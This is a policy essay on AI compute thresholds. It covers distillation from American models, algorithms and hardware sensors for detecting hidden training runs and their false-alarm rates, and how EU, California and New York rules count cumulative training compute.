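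Chinese research papers show in more detail what the teacher models supplied. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba had already done the pre-training, and the American models provided a small amount of high-quality material for the last stage of training. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

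The best recent evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.AI. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that the company had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and that one source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at American companies. If so, Z.AI had come to depend to some degree on the outputs of American models, but the report relies on anonymous sources. Sokhansanj recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test directly how much distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether open models could already provide the same help.

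### Chip limits and training thresholds

The dispute is closely tied to American chip controls, which restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced processors. Distilling from a good teacher model lets these companies get more from the chips they have. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a team can keep a useful answer from one expensive query and train on it many times. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has also required licences in order to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

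These measures limit who may use certain chips and models, and neither Anthropic nor the security agencies accused the Chinese companies of hiding a training run that had crossed a compute threshold. The distillation itself would have used far less compute than that. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, training a model with 10 billion active parameters on all of them once would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. False accounts are evidence that a developer concealed its access to a teacher model. An investigator would need records of the student model's own training to establish that the developer also concealed training compute.

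## What automatic detectors flag and how often they are wrong

A cloud provider can't investigate every restarted run, new training stage and small student model, so proposals for enforcing compute rules rely on software to pick out workloads for an inspector. Some of this software adds up operations from a provider's records, and some tries to recognise training from physical measurements, such as the current flowing into a chip. In experiments in 2026, detectors that used physical measurements usually recognised training correctly, but none of the experiments measured how often a detector would mistake honest splitting for structuring.

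### Labelling a single job

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms that cloud providers could run mostly on records they already keep. One labels each job, and the other adds up each customer's jobs.

The labelling algorithm uses the customer's own description of the job and three measurements:

- the total number of operations;
- the speed, in operations per second;
- the bandwidth, or how fast the machines in the job can exchange data.

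If the customer declares the job as training, the algorithm labels it "training" regardless of the measurements. Otherwise, it compares each measurement with a threshold and labels the job "training" if it reaches all three thresholds, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none.

The threshold for operations is deliberately low. For a law that applies from 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest labelling jobs from 10^24, because any one job could be part of a larger run. An average uninterrupted stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training, at 6.6 × 10^22 operations, would fall below that threshold but would still be labelled because of its speed and bandwidth.

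A single measurement is enough to label a workload "potentially training", so plenty of work that isn't training will get the label too. A climate simulation may need fast links between thousands of chips, and a popular chatbot can easily use more than 10^24 operations answering questions. Seferis and Fist accept these false positives in order to miss fewer hidden training runs.

### Adding up one customer's jobs

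The other algorithm looks for groups of jobs that could together make up one large training run:

1. It takes every period between the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of the latest, and collects the jobs in that period that might be training.
2. It finds sets of jobs that follow one another, adds up their operations, and divides by their total running time to get a combined speed.
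3. It finds sets of jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a certain amount of data, and does the same sums.
4. It repeats the sums for mixtures of consecutive and simultaneous jobs.

The algorithm returns "to-be-inspected" for that customer if any total reaches the legal threshold or any combined speed reaches a speed threshold. Otherwise it returns "benign".

Data exchange between simultaneous jobs is some evidence that they belong together, but the algorithm adds up consecutive jobs whether or not any weights passed from one to the next.

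Suppose a developer in California books time to train three unrelated models one after another, with a language model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a video model at 3 × 10^25 and a protein model at 2 × 10^25. The largest is at 60% of the state's threshold, so none of the three is a frontier model under SB 53. But the algorithm adds them up to 1.1 × 10^26 and returns "to-be-inspected". If the developer had trained all three at the same time on separate clusters, with no data passing between them, the algorithm would not have added them together and, on the totals alone, would have returned "benign".

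The speed threshold would probably catch this developer anyway. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that anyone staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, or some 2,600 chips running at the speed of Meta's Llama 3 run. Read literally, the algorithm requires an inspection for any training job above the threshold, even one that lasts an hour. With 10,000 chips, the developer in the example would need about 320 days to train the three models and would be inspected at the start of the first.

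One customer account can also cover many unrelated projects. A university that rents chips for all its departments might build up a large total from consecutive, unrelated jobs, even if it never trains anything close to a threshold.

The reason for adding up jobs so freely is that a developer could hide a large run by splitting it into small jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, in a game-theoretic model by the research institute RAND, the training of BLOOM could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. (The total, 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is somewhat more than the 6 × N × D formula gives.) But BigScience's real run, at 20 hours a job, was probably about 130 jobs of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP each. A rule strict enough to catch RAND's hypothetical evasion would also flag this legitimate run, which was split into more and smaller jobs.

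Seferis and Fist support their algorithms by reasoning through possible cases. They did not test the algorithms on real records, so nobody knows the false-alarm rate. They expect misses only if separate sites become able to train one frontier model while exchanging almost no data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling up.

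Microsoft's linked data centres and projects such as Covenant-72B exchange data with the outside world during training by design. Seferis and Fist treat such traffic as suspicious because training runs normally don't produce it, so their treatment of network traffic also needs updating. It would be correct to add up the linked jobs, since they train one model, but wrong to treat the traffic between them as a sign of bad intent.

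### What an unneeded inspection costs

Seferis and Fist's assumption that false alarms do little harm is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26 and a light inspection. They estimate that a frontier training run costs around $100 million and expect fewer than ten cloud providers to be able to host one. The developer of the three unrelated models might be able to resolve a false alarm in an afternoon by showing an inspector that each model started from its own random weights.

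The assumption is less likely to hold at lower thresholds. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed would monitor training from 10^22 FLOP, which would include BLOOM and Covenant-72B. Projects like these may have no compliance department, and Covenant-72B may not have a list of its participants' names. There would also be far more projects to inspect.

Inspections are expensive if work has to stop while they happen. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping a cluster of 10,000 chips idle costs $480,000 a day, not counting the delay to the product. Even without a pause, an inspector may need to see code, data or weights that the developer has never shown to its own cloud provider, and under an international treaty the inspector might work for a rival government.

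Repeated flags are a less obvious problem. A company that trains models all year would keep reaching the speed threshold. If the algorithm returns "to-be-inspected" for every large customer every week, it only gives inspectors the list they started with, of everyone who owns or rents a lot of chips.

### Recognising training from measurements on the chip

To add up the right jobs, a provider has to tell training from other work, and customers don't always declare what they are running. Seferis and Fist noted that the public datasets for testing this did not resemble frontier training. Several experiments in 2026 produced better data, though still on a small scale.

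In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Software collected these readings once a second, and none of them reveals a customer's code, data or weights. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200, using up to eight chips at a time. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference (running a finished model), and 185 were other work, including physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

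The detector was a random forest, a statistical model that takes a vote among several hundred decision trees. It correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows from runs it had not seen. It missed 1.1% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that did not.

A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a legitimate inference job running all day would produce about 88 false flags. The errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, in which case some customers would see none and others would see hundreds. Either way, a provider could not sensibly act on a single flagged window.

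The detector worked well on a new model of chip if it had been trained on a variety of others. It did slightly worse on new kinds of work. In a test on undisguised work that left one workload at a time out of the training data, its average accuracy on the missing workload was 97.6%. Rahman and Tajdari point out that real data centres run workloads they did not test, such as serving many users at once and processing large databases. Honest customers ordinarily do these things, and the detector's false-alarm rates on them are unknown.

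In a side experiment in the same paper, Rahman and Tajdari took 286 ways of running inference and similar non-training work on an H100 and measured the operations per byte moved to or from memory. In 35% of cases the figure was in the range typical of training, which is a problem for simpler detection methods. The labelling algorithm of Seferis and Fist uses different measurements, but they are about as coarse, so it might well label many honest inference jobs "potentially training".

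### Measuring the current from outside

A chip's readings about itself are useful only if the machine's owner can't alter them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. An inspector could own such a probe and so would not have to trust the operator's software.

They made 930 five-second recordings of honest work, using 17 open language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for language models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws noticeably less current while the optimiser updates the weights, a step that inference lacks. The tasks unrelated to AI were mostly single operations on a loop, such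 as sorting numbers or copying memory, so a real weather model, which mixes many operations, could be harder to classify.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that needs no examples of training. The operator declares in advance what the chip will do, an inspector records the current during that work, and the detector flags anything that departs from the recordings. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, all on one H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters.

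On a day of recordings held back for the test, the detector flagged 0.6% of five-second windows while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle. Kimpson then added a rule that an alarm starts only when the detector flags three out of five consecutive windows, and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The detector also flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training.

These are good results, but the chip generated text for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarm during that half hour, which is so short that the true alarm rate during text generation could still be as high as six an hour. One alarm per 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips with a separate monitor on each would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour. An inspector would have to combine the signals, which Kimpson did not test.

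Kimpson's detector also flags honest work that the recordings leave out. When they omitted prompt reading, it flagged every window of it. When they covered only a few minutes of text generation on one day, it flagged 29% of the same activity on other days. A company that started serving a new model, or forgot to declare something, could therefore trigger constant alarms. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan.

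The most worrying result for honest customers comes from Kimpson's test of two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. Reading prompts is a routine part of running a chatbot, but the detector trained only on honest recordings misclassified 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows as training. The other detector, which was also trained on recordings of disguised training to make it harder to fool, misclassified 100% of them. Kimpson's equipment and model differed from the original ones, which may explain why the detectors did not transfer well. But both were tested on the same recordings, so the gap between them must come from their training data.

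Disguising training cut its speed by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, but it could still evade detection. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the detection rate fell to 43% for the hardest unfamiliar disguise.

### One power meter for a whole data centre

Under an international agreement, an inspector might not be able to get near the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a meter on the electricity supply of an entire facility. In a large training run, all the chips use more power while they compute and less while they exchange results, in a shared cycle that repeats roughly once a second. Inference for many users has no such regular cycle.

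The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the detector tracks it over time using a method from sonar. Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated power data. They set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would cause a false alarm. At that threshold, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs. An operator could partly hide the rhythm, but in small-scale training this took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

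If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of windows, a facility would have about three false flags a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by weighing the evidence from all the windows so far before raising an alarm. Only three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run ended in a false alarm. The other detectors could use a similar method.

However, the low rate applies only if a real facility resembles the simulated one, and Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference with no measured data to check it against. They also tested three detection methods on five loads that were not training, and every method classified every load as training in at least 97% of cases. Two of the loads ran the calculations of training without producing a trained model, which an honest company would seldom do. The other three could occur in a law-abiding data centre: a non-AI program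 that repeats a cycle, inference requests that arrive in regular pulses, and the chips' automatic power control. Kimpson and colleagues had seen cycles of this last kind on a real A100 chip whenever its load varied.

If two activities produce the same pattern of power use, a detector that measures only power cannot distinguish them, even with a better meter.

Under a compute threshold, the facility may still be allowed to do fine-tuning or smaller training runs, which have a rhythm too. The detector can't reliably measure the size of a run, so a lawful run could set it off just as an unlawful one would.

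The table summarises the four experiments. Their rates are not directly comparable because the experiments used windows of different lengths and different kinds of honest work.

| Study | What it measured | Hardware | Success | False alarms or errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | the chip's own readings | nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | found 98.9% of training windows | 3.06% of 30-second windows without training |
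| Gargiulo and Kulp | supply current | one H200 | 97% of honest recordings classified correctly | 3% of recordings in the wrong class |
| Kimpson | supply current, compared with declared work | one H200 | found at least 99.9% of training windows | 0.6% of five-second windows generating text, 0.1% idle |
| Kimpson and colleagues | power of a whole data centre | simulation only | found at least 96% of undisguised runs | 1% of five-minute windows, by choice of threshold |

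### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 large workloads, of which five are structured. The detector flags 98% of structured workloads and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

- Correct flags: 5 × 0.98 = 4.9
- False flags: 995 × 0.02 = 19.9

Of about 25 flags, 20 are false, so a flagged developer has roughly an 80% chance of being innocent, even though the detector classifies about 98% of all workloads correctly.

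In general, if p is the share of workloads that are structured, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows, and much more on f than on d. In the example, raising d from 98% to 100% would add only a tenth of a correct flag. The table keeps d at 98% and varies p and f.

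| Structured workloads per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.9 | 49.8 | 91% |
| 5 | 2% | 4.9 | 19.9 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.9 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 50 | 2% | 49.0 | 19.0 | 28% |

The 5% row uses the error rate that Heim and colleagues thought might already be too high for a cloud provider. If five workloads in 1,000 were structured, a provider with that error rate would report about ten innocent customers for every guilty one.

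Published accuracy figures can hide this effect. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, 97% of the windows that the detector flagged contained training, but 62% of their runs were training. On a cluster where only 1% of windows contained training, about a quarter of the windows flagged by the same detector would contain it.

A second check helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the 25 flagged workloads go through another detector with the same error rates but unrelated errors, fewer than one false flag in total should remain, along with nearly all the correct ones. Two detectors that both measure power would not achieve this, because a chatbot with regular pulses of traffic could cause the same error in both. Checking each job's starting weights or asking the developer for an explanation would be more independent.

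### Honest training is still training

The calculations above are too favorable to the detectors because they use a 2% false-alarm rate for structuring, whereas the experiments measured false alarms for training. The two rates can differ greatly among customers who really are training models.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 workloads belong to honest developers whose training is in pieces because of crashes, time limits, planned stages or the use of several sites. A perfect detector of training would correctly flag all 600, along with the five structured workloads. If the regulator treated training in pieces as a sign of structuring, more than 99% of its suspects would be innocent, and better sensors would not lower that share.

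Most of those 600 developers would presumably have declared their training. For them, the labelling algorithm returns "training" without using any measurements, so a probe on the power cable adds no information. The detectors are most useful when a customer misdescribes a training job, for example as a weather simulation. A correct flag then contradicts the customer's description, which is evidence of concealment, though a carelessly completed form or a misunderstanding could also explain the mismatch.

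For openly declared training, adding up the operations narrows the list, since most developers never come near a threshold. The list still includes the three unrelated models, which only a comparison of the weights would separate, and developers who crossed the threshold in many small jobs and told the regulator.

None of the measurements in these studies shows why a job ended. To find out, an investigator would need the scheduler's settings, the failure logs, or the engineers' messages from planning the run.

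## Counting compute over a model's whole history

A regulator can avoid most questions about motive by adding up all the compute in a model's lineage. Ten jobs of 10^24 FLOP then count the same as one job of 10^25 FLOP, whether the developer split the work because machines failed or to stay under a threshold. Motive still matters if someone has hidden part of the total.

The European Union and California both count compute roughly this way. Any such rule has to define which operations belong in the total and what happens when a different company continues the training.

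### What the European guidelines count

The EU AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" compute used for training. The Act's preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of activities that count, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

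The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The provider is the company or other body that puts the model on the market under its own name. All the training stages of K2-Horizon's largest model would therefore count toward one compute total, and so would a new version that the same team built on those weights a year later. When several organisations train a model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator, so the compute used at every site of a joint run would normally count toward one total too.

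This rule counts later stages of any size. OpenAI probably made o1 by adding a small amount of compute to GPT-4o, and that compute would count because the company trained both models.

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Computation | Must the provider count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | yes |
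| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | yes |
| The earlier training of weights that the model inherits or merges | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | no |
| Testing the model | no |
| Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something | no |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | no |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | no |
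| Recomputing activations to save memory | no |

Generating samples that are later discarded can account for much of the total compute. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and all 100 count. Suppose the model generates the samples itself and they are equally long. At two operations per parameter for each generated token and six for each training token, generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on ten of them takes 60. Generation therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute, and most of the generated text is discarded.

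The guidelines don't mention training steps lost in a crash, or updates rejected in a joint run such as Covenant-72B. Neither contributes to the finished model, so a provider could probably leave both out of the count.

The exclusion of teacher models matters because the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge described the guidelines as counting the original model's compute towards a distilled model's total. The text excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even if teacher and student count as the same model. But the rule on private synthetic data would probably cover the teacher's predictions, which can require a great deal of compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters. If it had made predictions for all 22 trillion tokens in the training of its student, Maverick, the compute would have been:

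2 × 2.88 × 10^11 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than the European threshold and almost six times the compute of Maverick's own training. But Behemoth was still in training at the time, so many of the predictions may have been a by-product of that training. The guidelines don't explain how to divide compute that served two models.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had recommended leaving reusable synthetic data out of the compute count in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They argued that auditors would struggle to find such data in a training set or to tell which model produced it. They also pointed out that a developer who buys answers from a closed model can't easily measure the compute used on another company's machines. The Commission nevertheless included private synthetic data, which the Act's preamble mentions by name.

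### The margin of error

The guidelines let providers estimate the total either with the 6 × N × D formula or from the chips' speed and running time. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggested that providers report both estimates and take the geometric mean, and that regulators look more closely if the two are far apart.

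The Commission requires only one estimate, which should be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the 10^25 threshold without knowing it. To be sure of staying below the threshold, the provider would need an estimate no higher than about 7.7 × 10^24. Providers must document their method and assumptions, so an investigator could later check whether an estimate that turned out too low was reasonable at the time.

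These counting rules do not seem to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from 30 July, lists that month's amendments to the Act, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps. It mentions no change to how compute is counted. The summary gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's page gives 18 July 2025.

### One provider and four jobs

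Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds three stages of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. The table lists compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Job | Compute | Running total | Later stages together, as a share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0 | 6.0 | none |
| Stage 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| Stage 2 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 50% |
| Stage 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 75% |

The largest job uses 60% of the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total passes the threshold two-thirds of the way through stage 3. If one company did all the work, the model would be presumed under the Act to have high-impact capabilities. This would also be true if machine failures had broken the base run into 500 jobs.

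The guidelines expect the company to estimate its total before pre-training starts. An estimate of 6 × 10^24 would not require a notification, but the company would have to track the model's compute for the rest of the model's life. Once the company could tell that the model would cross the threshold, it would have two weeks to notify the Commission. That point would probably come when managers approved stage 3, some time before that stage finished. The company could contest the classification in the same notification.

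Erben and colleagues proposed exempting small operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, to spare developers some record-keeping. This exemption would not cover the three stages here, which make up 43%. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption.

### When another company does the later stages

The European result is different if the first company releases the base model and another company adds the three stages. The second company, which the Commission calls a downstream modifier, becomes a provider with its own duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

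One third of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so no single stage reaches the threshold. The outsider would end up with the same weights as the single company in the previous example, trained with the same 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but might have none of a provider's duties.

The threshold is a fraction of the original model's compute because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. A fixed limit would be stricter for large models. The Commission expects that once a modifier has used that much compute, the model will have changed significantly and the original provider could not have foreseen the new risks. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed number, which is a third of 10^25 if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 if it isn't.

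A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the modifier takes on all the safety duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these obligations as arising in exceptional circumstances, and most fine-tuning stays far below the threshold. Cursor's Composer 2 is an exception because Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the threshold.

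Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the threshold in the final guidelines applies only to outsiders, so an original developer can't use it to exclude its own small updates. Who counts as an outsider can be hard to decide, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's website and never holds the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

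### Whether an outsider's stages add up

The guidelines compare the compute used for "the modification" with that of the original model. They don't address a series of modifications by the same company.

There is good reason to add the stages together, because the Commission set the line at a third expecting that much training to change a model significantly, and three stages of 25% can change a model about as much as one of 75%. If the stages are added, the outsider in the example crosses the line a third of the way through stage 2. As a provider, it would presumably also have to count the training of the weights it inherited. Its total would then pass 10^25 during stage 3, as the single company's did.

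On the other hand, a company might make three unrelated changes over several years, each for a different customer, and reasonably regard them as separate modifications. The Commission also wants the great majority of people who adapt models to be free of these duties. It is also unclear which model is the "original" at each stage. If it is the model from the previous stage, stage 2 adds only 20% (1.5 out of 7.5) and stage 3 only 17% (1.5 out of 9).

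Adding up the stages fits the Act's "cumulative" threshold better, but a company that read the guidelines the other way would not be acting in bad faith. The question is even harder when several companies are involved. If three unrelated firms each added one stage and passed the weights on, none of them would have reached a third, even counting all the compute it used. The Commission could still decide to classify the final model as a systemic-risk model.

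An AI Office document has since addressed models that another company modifies. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the duties may shift depending on how much the model is modified and who has operational control of the result. Neither factor depends on the number of jobs, which is another reason to look at the stages together.

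### California and New York

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If every figure in the four-job example were ten times larger, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just above the state's threshold, although no single job would cross it, as in Europe.

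SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third line. Read literally, its definition of a frontier developer might cover any company that materially modified a model already above 10^26 operations, even if the modification took very little compute. The law also has no list like the Commission's of what to leave out, so developers have to decide for themselves whether to count the compute spent on discarded samples or a teacher model's predictions.

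An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the starting model was already above the main threshold and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that a developer could have started from a model at 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it heavily without the fine-tuning compute being counted. SB 53 closes this gap by adding the compute from original and later training together.

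The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own law when California's governor signed SB 53. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only for models whose compute cost more than $100 million. It explicitly counted a model distilled from one above the threshold as a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. New York's governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and may have changed these definitions.

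The distillation clause is one way to regulate models distilled from large ones without adding up any operations. Neither SB 53 nor the European guidelines has a comparable clause. However, California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

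### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos think counting all fine-tuning would be impractical. They note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama. They propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". This would settle the question the European guidelines leave open. In the four-job example, 15% of the base is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so each stage would count on its own.

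The 15% comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos use the relationship:

new loss / old loss = (new compute / old compute)^(−0.15)

They estimate that a model's measured loss varies by about 1% by chance, so a drop of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that the model has really improved. With the left side set to 0.98:

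new compute / old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A detectable improvement therefore takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

This derivation applies the exponent of 0.15 to the whole loss, which is a weakness. In the scaling law, which comes from the 2022 Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponent describes only the part of the loss above 1.69, the fitted minimum for any amount of compute. Chinchilla, the paper's main model, had a fitted loss of about 1.94, which is about 0.25 above that minimum. Reducing the whole loss by 2% would mean removing about 0.04 of that 0.25, which by the same law would take about three times the original compute. On that calculation, the line should be around 200% instead of 15%.

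The law also assumes that the developer enlarges both the model and the data, but fine-tuning normally leaves the model's size unchanged. The law describes error in predicting ordinary text, whereas fine-tuning is often meant to improve particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which extra training with 0.1–1% of the original compute greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks. The 15% figure may still be a useful compromise, but scaling laws don't establish it as the point where new abilities appear.

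A sharp line of this kind also makes the counted compute jump when fine-tuning crosses it. Take a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations under a limit of 10^26. If the developer adds 14% through fine-tuning, the true total is 1.03 × 10^26, but the fine-tuning doesn't count and the model stays below the limit. At 16%, all the fine-tuning counts and the model exceeds the limit. The European rule for a single provider avoids this jump because it counts every stage.

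### An example that does not follow from the rule

Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate their proposal with the American reporting threshold of the time, 10^26 operations. They write that with the 15% rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations "would fall within the threshold", but the arithmetic does not support this. Fine-tuning such a model with 15% of its original compute adds 2.25 × 10^24 operations, for a total of about 1.7 × 10^25, or 17% of the threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take 8.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, or 567% of the original compute.

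The smallest base model that 15% of extra compute would take over the threshold is:

10^26 / 1.15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^25 operations

The figure of 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of the threshold, so they may have confused the amount of fine-tuning with the size of the base model. The mistake also affects their estimate of the burden on regulators. They reasoned that enforcement would be feasible because fewer than ten developers had trained models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Even fewer would have trained one above 8.7 × 10^25, so the rule would probably be easier to enforce than they suggested, at least while fine-tuning remains a small addition.

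### Lower thresholds for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest two rules for distillation and similar forms of reuse. The first would regulate every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student itself used, which is close to what New York's legislators passed. The second would lower the threshold for reused models in proportion to the compute that reuse saves. They estimate that saving at up to about tenfold, which would lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP and the American one to 10^25.

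Some of the paper's examples support a saving of about tenfold. One student model, MiniMA, took 50 times less compute than its teacher, and models that began by learning from an already trained one needed about a tenth as many training steps. But other figures in the paper are much lower. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another student, DistilBERT, was only 40% smaller than its teacher. Tenfold is closer to the top of the range than the middle, so a threshold based on it would treat many students as more capable than they are.

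A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would also affect very small projects. Fine-tuning the *s1* model took only 26 minutes, but pre-training its Qwen base had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the total included inherited weights, as in the European guidelines, *s1* would be well over the lowered threshold unless an exemption such as the one-third line applied. Pistillo and Villalobos expected the threshold to affect few developers, because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above it at the time, but they acknowledged that reuse takes few resources and that the number could grow. A team of six had made one of their examples, a student model called Orca.

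### A ledger that chips could keep

So far, each of these rules relies on developers to report their own totals. A secure chip could instead keep a running count from one job to the next. The chip would use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one weight in a model's file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint.

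A ledger based on fingerprints could work as follows:

1. When a job starts, the chip calculates the fingerprint of the weights it loads and looks for a signed record that ends with the same fingerprint.
2. If it finds one, it starts counting from the total in that record. If the weights are new and random, it starts from zero.
3. It counts the operations performed during the job.
4. Whenever the job saves a checkpoint, the chip signs a new record with the fingerprint of the starting weights, the new total, and the fingerprint of the saved weights.

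In the four-job example, the record for the base model would end at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Stage 1 would load the same weights, so its count would begin there and end at 7.5 × 10^24. The count would carry over even if a different company ran stage 1 or ran it in another country. The regulator would see only the fingerprints and totals, or just a yes-or-no answer.

Counting compute over a model's whole history would solve the problem of the counter resetting to zero, since every restart after a crash begins from a saved checkpoint. It would also handle steps lost in a crash, which would drop out of the total because none of the checkpoints leading to the finished model would include them.

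Researchers have proposed parts of such a system. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors could then check a sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that explains each fingerprint. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed putting a separate processor next to each AI chip, in a tamper-proof case, to check the chip's work against rules that the parties could update. Such a processor would be well suited to keeping a running total of compute.

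The four steps are harder to engineer than they sound. In a large run, each chip holds only part of the weights and does a tiny part of the work, so thousands of chips would have to combine their fingerprints and counts at every save. The fingerprint also has to be computed from the weights in a standard order, or the chain will appear to break whenever a run moves to a different arrangement of chips.

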